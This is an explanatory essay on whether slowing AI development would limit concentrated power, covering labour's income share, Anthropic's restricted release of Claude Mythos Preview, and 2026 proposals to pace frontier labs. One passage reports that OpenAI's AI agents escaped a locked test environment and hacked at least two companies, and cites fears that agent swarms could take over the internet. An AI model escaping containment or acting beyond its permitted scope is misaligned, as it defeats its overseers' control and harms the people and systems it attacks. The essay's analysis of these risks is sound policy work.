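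Hadshar offered two explanations for Norway. Its democratic institutions may already have been strong when the oil money arrived, in which case countries could use a slowdown to strengthen theirs before AI revenue arrives. Or Norway may depend less on oil. A slowdown would then only postpone the trouble, since she expects all revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few oil states to tell which explanation is right. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, an economics paper about automation and wages, Autor and Kausik (2026) mention a third feature of Norway, which is that it invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

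Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote today, and that voters would be outraged if anyone tried to remove that right. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote. She imagines a possible future in which parties use AI supplied by large technology companies to choose their candidates, voters pick whoever promises the most generous payments, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Today's pensioners are some evidence against this, since they keep their political influence after they stop working, but the state they live in still depends on other people's work.

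### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country or company could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if its economy tripled while all others did not grow, as in the Apex scenario, its share would reach half. 80,000 Hours treats a share above half as a starting condition for outgrowing the world. The leader would also have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

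Suppose that an economy starts with half of world output and grows at a yearly rate *g*, while the rest of the world grows at *r*. The number of years until it has 99% is

years = ln 99 / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*)).

If the leader's economy grows 20% a year and its rivals' economies grow 2%, its output grows about a hundredfold relative to theirs in about 28 years. If the leader grows only 4% a year, this takes about 237 years, which gives rivals a long time to copy its technology or form an alliance against it. A slowdown that applied to everyone would therefore make it much harder for the leader to gain power by outgrowing its rivals.

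### AI advisers and what people know

In the Apex scenario, the president loses the argument over the merger because nearly everyone gets advice from AI that favours the same companies. The bias could be deliberate, or nobody may have thought carefully about how the training would skew the advice. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the routes to concentrated power and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration on its own.

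Qureshi was sceptical, citing research that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than one might think. She also expected people to distrust an AI's account of its own developer. Hadshar replied that journalists and judges may be more important checks than the general public, and that they will need AI to keep up with the amount of new material. She accepts that AI could also make fact-checking much better and that things might turn out fine, but she worries that the powerful could find out more with the best systems than everyone else could with ordinary ones.

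In this scenario, a slowdown makes events easier to follow without AI, but it also gives a subtle bias more years to influence what people believe.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a more general argument, which requires neither a jump in capabilities nor anyone who seeks power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, and the paper suggests that this dependence may do more than deliberate steering to keep them serving human interests. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, the paper argues, autocratic governments' need to invest in education helped bring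 about democracy two generations later.

AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that did not. The winners could spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

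Power might then lie with AI systems rather than a few people, so gradual disempowerment is broader than power concentration. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she separates the two mainly for simplicity, because much the same forces could lead to either. The remedies differ more than the causes, since an audit can find a loyalty someone has hidden in an AI system but does little about a trend nobody planned.

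The argument is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society that did not depend on human labour. We can also infer little from it about a long slowdown. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* among other accounts, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Repression may need less than superintelligence

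Many people who fear concentrated power worry mainly about superintelligence. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that whoever controlled such a system could defeat the army and ignore the legislature. The post says slow progress is one of two possible ways to avoid this outcome, but only if control of AI stays widely distributed at every step. It describes this as unlikely because the best systems need supercomputers and developers have strong reasons not to share their systems.

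But a government can oppress its citizens with AI much weaker than superintelligence. Secret police have always lacked the staff to listen to everyone, and software that transcribes speech, recognises faces and summarises messages removes much of that limit. Bostrom imagined a compulsory "freedom tag", worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send the police or a drone.

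A pause just below superintelligence would therefore leave the tools of repression in place. It would stop developers from training stronger models, but the police could still buy more cameras and find better uses for the models they had. A ruler might get ten or twenty years to install these tools everywhere and remove opponents, with no new technology to threaten the ruler's control.

This is a serious objection to relying on a pause, but it doesn't show that continuing at full speed would be better. Without the pause, the same ruler would have the same tools and soon stronger ones. The pause would make matters worse only if faster progress would have weakened the ruler, for instance by helping the opposition more than the police.

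The effect of a pause also depends heavily on when it begins. Bostrom's surveillance system still needs officers, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. AI slightly below superintelligence could probably replace them, so an earlier pause leaves a ruler more dependent on people. Delay also gives working courts and elections time to limit surveillance, though it mostly helps a ruler who already controls them.

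### What people could do with slower change

Almost nobody wants extreme power concentration, not even most people who are powerful now. Hadshar gives two main reasons why people might still fail to prevent it: change may be too fast for institutions, or people may not understand what is happening. A slowdown directly addresses the problem of speed, since elections, court cases and new laws can keep up better, and it makes the lack of understanding less severe.

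A slowdown also gives rival states time. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. A slowdown that stops any one state from pulling far ahead preserves such rivals.

Societies also learn from experience. Kulveit and colleagues describe how, over a few decades, people became more aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media algorithms. They call this kind of learned defence cultural "antibodies" and worry that AI will produce new hazards faster than people can develop antibodies to them.

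But gradual change can be harder to notice. Hadshar doubts that business leaders could easily distinguish ordinary collusion from the start of a permanent loss of power. Other issues, such as unemployment or the threat of war, would compete for attention. Capital owners might also become so rich that they see no reason to object.

### Labour's share of income so far

Several of these routes start with a fall in the share of income that goes to workers, which economists can measure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports a share of 66.2% for late 1960.

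Most of this decline happened before companies had today's AI. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the sustained fall to the early 2000s, after decades at around 63%. The drop since the pandemic resembles those after earlier recessions, and the bank's economists found little sign of a new phenomenon. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also thinks the productivity gains behind the latest fall largely predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). But he expects the share to keep falling if a few firms continue to capture the gains, and he doesn't consider 50% a floor.

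AI is still spreading through the economy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. If development paused, the remaining firms could still adopt existing AI, so labour's share of income could continue to fall. Productivity growth does not yet look unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947.

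Average pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, because the average hourly wage equals that share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60% to 54% while output per hour rises by a quarter, wages rise by 12.5%. Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and that its decline accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their model assumes competitive markets. If companies use market power to keep more of the income, a falling share lowers wages.

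Voters might not notice in time that they are losing bargaining power, because their pay could rise for years while it happens. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them.

### How institutions have responded

The labour share is an imperfect test of whether slow change prompts a correction. In the United States it fell by about ten percentage points in roughly a quarter of a century, while the government published the figures every quarter, and no policy reversed it. Perhaps voters did not mind, because pay was still rising. Economists also disagree about the causes, which makes a remedy harder to choose. Still, the decline shows that people can have time and good statistics and not act. The country kept holding competitive elections throughout, so a fall of this size has not ended democracy.

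Institutions have been slow to regulate AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which he says is vastly more than they have to do now. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI-enabled power concentration.

The rest of the economic argument is still conjecture. Nobody has measured what happens to a democracy when human work becomes nearly worthless, or how far biased AI advice could sway a legislature. The US government is also far from the position the Apex scenario describes for 2032. Personal income and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of its revenue in 2024, and while that lasts, it has a strong financial reason to care whether people have jobs.

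A slowdown may not preserve people's economic leverage for long. Even under Plan A, a proposal for a slowdown lasting until 2040, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Delay therefore protects the distribution of power only if people use the time to build checks that will still work when nobody needs their labour. A public fund that owns part of the AI industry could give citizens an income that does not depend on the government's goodwill, provided the government cannot easily raid the fund. Courts and legislatures would need AI advisers that are not controlled by the companies under their oversight. People have the best chance of winning such measures while they can still strike and the state still depends on their taxes.

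## Withholding Claude Mythos Preview while development continued

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave around fifty organisations access for defensive security work, and its staff kept using the model. A year earlier, Davidson and colleagues had warned that exclusive access could help someone carry out a coup. Anthropic said its aim was to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers, but the case also provides dates and numbers for how far insiders can get ahead of everyone else.

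### What the model could do

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

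The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed this simulation in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so these results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against well-protected targets.

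Anthropic restricted the model because the same skills help people repair software and attack it. A footnote in the model's safety document, the *System Card* (2026), says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this. Anthropic could have decided otherwise, and the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that in theory the company could even have used the software flaws itself.

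### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners were Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

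These partners were a sensible choice for defence, because a flaw in their software can affect billions of people. But several of them already dominate AI chips and compute, so the release gave very powerful companies a new capability. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's own uses included AI research.

### A slower release, not slower development

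Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, then let staff begin using it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The version that completed both of AISI's simulations was newer than the one AISI had tested before, so the model improved while the public had no access to it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

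Anthropic also limits Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic first planned to weaken such answers without telling users, which would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry reaction, it reversed this within 48 hours and now visibly sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. thezvi considers it legitimate for a company to stop competitors from using its product to build rival models. But this limit may affect the distribution of power more than the limit on hacking does, because the leading company reserves for itself the use of its best model that could most widen the capability gap.

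### How long outsiders waited

How long the public waited for an equivalent model depends on what counts as equivalent. On 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. But OpenAI gave only vetted users unrestricted use of its models' hacking skills, so the public did not immediately get full access to them.

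Open-weight models spread capabilities further, because anyone can download them, run them and try to remove their safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5, TechInformed reports.

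| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces restricted access, which some partners have had for several weeks | 1.4 |
| 30 April | A generally available rival, GPT-5.5, is comparable in cybersecurity | 2.1 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards | 3.5 |
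| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3, which is still behind | 5.0 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models | 7.4 |

Anthropic therefore had about two months before the first rival appeared on general sale. An open-weight equivalent took more than five months. In July, AISI found that on narrower security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The lag in 2025 had been six to ten months. But AISI warned that this finding did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

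The three-and-a-half-month wait for Fable 5 was not unusual. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. In November, there was still a gap in hacking skills between Anthropic's public and restricted models. The public model still routes many security questions to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The restricted Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

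Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not compress two years of AI progress into one. If that is right, research was running at less than twice its ordinary speed, and the fifteen weeks before Fable 5 brought less than thirty weeks of ordinary progress. At the tenfold speed that Forethought considers possible, fifteen weeks would bring almost three years of ordinary progress.

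### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures for bugs of every severity, with 1,596 disclosed across 281 projects and 97 patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

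Anthropic expected more patches to follow, since developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that the data looked odd, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's figures suggest a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, but AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5 partly supports Schneier.

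His complaint about trust is harder to answer. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy. But that secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the restricted release achieved enough to justify it. The head start clearly helped companies that could repair their own software quickly, but it did less for everyone who depends on software maintained by volunteers with many bugs to fix.

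### Who chooses the users

Anthropic decided which organisations were important enough to protect and which it could trust. No public body had set criteria for this, and an organisation that Anthropic left out could not appeal to an independent authority. Anthropic seems to have used this power responsibly, but a different company might not. A foreign government that wanted to check its hospitals or power grid with the best available tool also had to depend on an American company.

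From June it also had to depend on the American government. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter contained no details of the security concern.

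Later that month the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved organisations. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

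The order is some evidence that enforcement concentrates power. It did not stop Anthropic from developing stronger models, but for a few weeks it let officials decide who could use the existing ones. It was also a check on the company. Whether such a check spreads power depends on whether officials must give reasons and whether anyone can challenge their decisions.

### The danger of wider access

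Giving everyone the unrestricted model would have removed Anthropic's control over access, but it would also have helped attackers. AI that can hack would reduce the number of people needed for a coup. A small group might shut down communications or government computers at a critical moment with far fewer experts than it would need today. If armies came to rely on autonomous weapons, hackers could disable some and take over others to keep loyal forces from intervening.

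According to this argument, withholding a model only delays the spread of its capabilities, because competitors and eventually open-weight developers will build something similar. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. AISI sees the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder. How much the delay helps depends on how many flaws people fix during it, so slow patching is a more serious problem than the number of undiscovered bugs.

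The step from hacking to a coup is still speculative. British and American testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A military network is a much harder target, and plotters who shut one down would still have to get people to obey them.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google also restricted a model, but much more briefly. On 28 October, it released Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google said the model scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which manages this early access, gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. On 10 November, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists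 and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

The restriction lasted thirteen days, compared with nine weeks between the Glasswing announcement and Fable 5. It could hardly have concentrated much power, because Carbon scored 59 on one general index of AI capability and customers could already buy rivals that scored 58 and 57. It also gave defenders little time, since a serious bug that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. A short restriction among close competitors does little harm or good. The thirteen days don't include any time Google's own staff had with the model before anyone else.

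### Sharing access without releasing everything

A legal deadline could limit the gap between internal and public models. If a law had given developers 60 days from first internal use to general release, Anthropic would have had to release Mythos Preview by 25 April. On 22 May, it still thought that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. The law could instead require a company to stop using a model internally until the company was ready to release it. Delaying a release would then also slow development, but inspectors would have to know what every developer was running on its own computers.

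Sharing access with selected institutions avoids some of this trouble. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. He also wants checks on companies, because he doubts that either companies or governments can safely be given full control of AI. His plan would require testing by qualified third parties and let the government block the deployment of dangerous models.

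These measures would close only part of the gap. The right to equal AI would help a citizen in a dispute with the state, but not a competitor or a legislature trying to keep up with an AI company. A power to block deployment might not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff, unless the law counts internal use as deployment. Davidson and colleagues propose that a company's overseers should have the same capabilities as its leaders, which comes closer to closing the gap.

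Such access would have to include the restricted version. An auditor who asked Fable 5.2 to look for security flaws might get an answer from a weaker model, while the company under audit could use Mythos 5.2. Courts and legislatures would also need their own technical staff and a secure place to run the model, or they would depend on the developer to interpret the results.

Someone would still have to decide who qualifies. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually run projects like Glasswing. The expanded programme Anthropic launched in October lets security professionals apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation, but they apply to Anthropic itself.

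## Anthropic's 2026 proposal to slow the leading companies

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it chose the model's users itself and went on developing stronger models. By the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for laws that would slow this development at Anthropic and its closest rivals. Because Anthropic is one of the leading companies, critics suspect that these laws would protect its position.

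### From an employees' letter to a draft law

In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. He wanted tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development that same month. The company also disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

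On 28 July, employees of several leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools for one, in case it ever became necessary. A few days later Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself responded that it hoped to contribute to such work under the government's lead, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

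A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, one of them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were now helping to build their successors.

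The evaluation organisation METR later examined Anthropic's research and supported the second point. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty.

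Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's actions. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

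On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies would keep training stronger models, but more slowly.

### What the law would require

The outline has five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
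- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that it follows them.
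- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company whose model reaches a certain level of capability may not train or deploy it unless safety and security have improved to match.

In June, Amodei asked only for a power over deployment. The November version also covers models that a company keeps for its own staff, which is where exclusive access begins. Embedded evaluators would make that access less exclusive, because a few people who don't work for the chief executive would see what the strongest systems can do.

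The waiting period is the most unusual part of the proposal. If a company finished a new model in March, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model to design the next one until May or June. This would barely slow the company if AI contributes little to research or if new models appear once a year, but it would matter more as an intelligence explosion got going. With a 90-day wait, one model could help to build the next at most about four times a year, however fast the company could otherwise train them. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is also when the danger is greatest according to the argument from speed.

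Even so, the delay might be modest. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models a 60 to 90 day wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. The delays are small partly because research continues with the older model during each wait. Two to five months would also be little help to a legislature, since the European Union took about 40 months to pass its AI Act.

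Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls this an input limit in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He distinguishes it from speed limits and from safety gates, which a company must pass before it goes further. Amodei's outline contains gates and a speed limit. Leicht thinks input limits are easy to measure and agree on but fairly easy to game, and he would combine all three.

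### What Anthropic does already

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and paused public releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, and that postponing the training run gains only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that Amodei proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop. He supposes that AI might need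 six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Amodei notes that six weeks is a long time in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true of the competition between them, but it doesn't make six weeks long enough for anyone outside the industry to respond.

The stop on general releases affects the distribution of power differently, because it widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Anthropic's researchers can use a new model for safety and security work immediately and to improve the next model after 14 days, but the public has to wait until Anthropic improves its filters. As with Mythos Preview, this gap may be the result of a sensible precaution against hackers.

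### What Amodei says about concentrated power

Amodei accepts much of the argument that rapid AI progress could help someone seize power. In June he wrote that the power intelligence confers and the pace of AI progress together create "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". One of his examples is an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He proposed that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal panel, and that governments should never use fully autonomous weapons against their own people. These rules address Davidson and colleagues' concern about obedient armies more directly than any delay would.

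Amodei worries about companies too, and recalls that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and Amodei thinks the industry should look for stronger mechanisms. But his two reasons for slowing down in September, the acceleration of AI research and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, had more to do with people's control over AI than with some people's control over others.

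In August the investor Gavin Baker pressed Amodei on whether regulation would put AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians. Amodei replied that regulation and wide distribution are a false choice. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because capability grows with compute. In his view, open-weight models help somewhat, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, and those are roughly the same companies. He compared good regulation to a court system, which can feel elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

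The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation concentrates power. But it depends on institutions that behave like courts, publishing their reasons and allowing appeals. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came with neither published reasons nor a right of appeal, at least at first. Amodei now wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

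A better measure would leave officials less discretion. In November OpenAI's Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its model much more capable.

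### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its regulator. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines ("trunk carriers") in 40 years. Critics on both the left and the right make this charge about AI regulation. According to Fortune (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) says Trump is wrong that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

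Opponents make the same charge against pauses that go well beyond Amodei's plan. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in a letter to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected it as the wrong solution in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026). The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares the pause to India's "License Raj", a permit system under which large firms hired lawyers, cultivated officials and survived, while small firms stayed small.

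A slowdown might entrench the leaders in at least four ways, and the evidence for them differs.

Compliance has fixed costs. If tests, audits and secure offices for evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies, and says that California's SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue. Parekh describes the November outline as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. These limits protect start-ups well, but they do less for a company that is just reaching the frontier, which takes on the full cost just as it starts to threaten the leaders.

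Rules on open-weight models could remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July against restricting such models, and that Anthropic did not. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that making superintelligence widely available would guard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's tests to letting the makers of original drugs design an approval process too expensive for any generic to pass.

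Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He supports testing them as they approach the frontier. Even a neutral test might be harder for open-weight models to pass, because Anthropic can update the filters around Fable 5, but an open-weight developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Open-weight developers might then be allowed to release models that trail the leading ones, but not models that match them.

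The leaders may also influence the people who check them. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's own funders would not be independent, and that evaluators earning a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited, more than bank supervision.

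Karpf wrote this in September about a promise that Anthropic could withdraw. The November outline would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models, which answers his point about force. It leaves open who would pay the evaluators and how much. A levy on all frontier companies could fund a public agency that hires the evaluators and bars them from joining those companies for some years. This would make the evaluators less dependent on the companies, though the agency would still struggle to match industry salaries.

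Finally, NPR's Bobby Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the leading companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

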